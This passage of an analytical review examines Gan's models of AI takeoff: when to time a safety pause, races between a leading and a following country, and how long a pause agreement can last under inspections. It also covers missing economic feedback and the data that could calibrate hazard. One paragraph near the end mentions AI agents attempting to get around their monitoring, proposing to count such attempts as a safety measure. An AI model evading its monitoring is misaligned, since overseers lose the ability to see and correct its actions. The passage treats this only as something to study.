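Learning first works well here because knowledge gained from a weak AI protects equally well against a strong one. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff, and that half of what people learn at the start is useless by the end, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the first month to the tenth. The pause then lowers the risk to 27 percent instead of 15 percent. If both sides accept his equations, they disagree only about how quickly safety knowledge goes out of date and how much more researchers can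 learn from better AI.

### When the rival is another country

A rule that binds every American company doesn't bind Chinese ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts two countries into the takeoff model, one six months behind the other. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader pauses, the follower has fewer of these discoveries left to draw on as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

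When the follower is racing, some domestic rules lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's. A monthly limit on risk does this because it slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI of its own. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly. This reverses the AI Futures Project's ranking of its own options, at least in Gan's calibration.

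Both countries are safer if both pause, but each could gain by advancing in secret. Inspections can deter this as long as the other country has time to respond. That time shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. After 18.9 months of the pause, it drops below 6.9 months, and the inspections needed to prevent cheating would then cost more than the agreement is worth.

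| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

On these numbers, Plan A's five-year pause from 2035 to 2040 would need much cheaper monitoring, much faster responses to violations, or a limit on the growth of compute. The dates depend on what Gan assumes each country would gain and pay. The claim that a pause gets harder to sustain over time is easier to defend, because breaking an agreement becomes more tempting as unused compute accumulates.

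### The missing economy

Computing power in Gan's model keeps growing at the same rate whatever developers do. Over 69 months it grows about 2,900-fold, while AI improves very slowly. That growth would require a 290-fold rise in spending even if computing power became ten times cheaper. In GATE, spending on chips comes out of output. If slower progress meant lower revenue, developers would buy fewer chips and the takeoff would last longer. If computing power stopped growing after 18 months, the takeoff would last about 27 years at the research share that the common rule sets.

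If the model included an economy, developers could raise money on the promise of winning and spend it on more compute, so the size of the prize would affect how fast compute grew. A leader could use its revenue to extend its lead. The prize might also grow as AI took over more work, which would make the last months of the race the most competitive as well as the most dangerous.

Gan's paper on who gives up compute for safety does part of this, but it measures customers' services on his own index, not in money or GDP, and it leaves out wages and investment. He finds that if customers would get more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff, they lose less when the compute for more safety research is taken from them than when capability research is slowed. Otherwise they lose less when capability research is slowed, because waiting then matters less to them.

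A model that fully combined a race with a takeoff would have rivals choose both investment and safety, and their sales would fund the next generation of AI. It would also have to account for people outside the race, whose wages and lives depend on the result.

### Which data would set the hazard

The model's most important unknown is how much safety research reduces the chance of a disaster. Gan points out that nobody has measured this, yet it determines what a regulator can promise. In his example, a regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5 percent a month in total while delaying no stage of development by more than a year. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no rule can achieve both. If it is at least 69 percent as productive, a year of safety research followed by development achieves both.

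Researchers can't observe disasters, but they can count smaller failures, such as attempts by an AI agent to get around its monitoring. If a new safety method halved the rate of such attempts in one model but reduced it by only a quarter in the next, that would be evidence that knowledge loses value as AI improves. Comparing failures soon after a new model arrives with failures after months of steady use would help separate step hazard from state hazard. These data would show how the hazard changes, but to find its level, researchers would still have to estimate how often a small failure could turn into an irreversible one.

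The value of a head start should be easier to measure. Comparing companies' sales before and after a rival releases a better model would show how many customers an extra month in the lead brings. Gan could then use this estimate for κ instead of choosing a value to fit an assumed research share, which would make the speed of the race a testable prediction. Market data would not include what companies expect to gain from reaching superintelligence first, which may be the larger part of the prize.

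Some of the other inputs can already be checked. Gan cites figures from Anthropic for 2026, when the company used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week and paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of its spending on compute. His model gives safety about 9 percent of research compute and customers 45 percent of all compute. Anthropic's spending on compute also doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. That matches the growth rate he assumes, but it covers only one company and one year.
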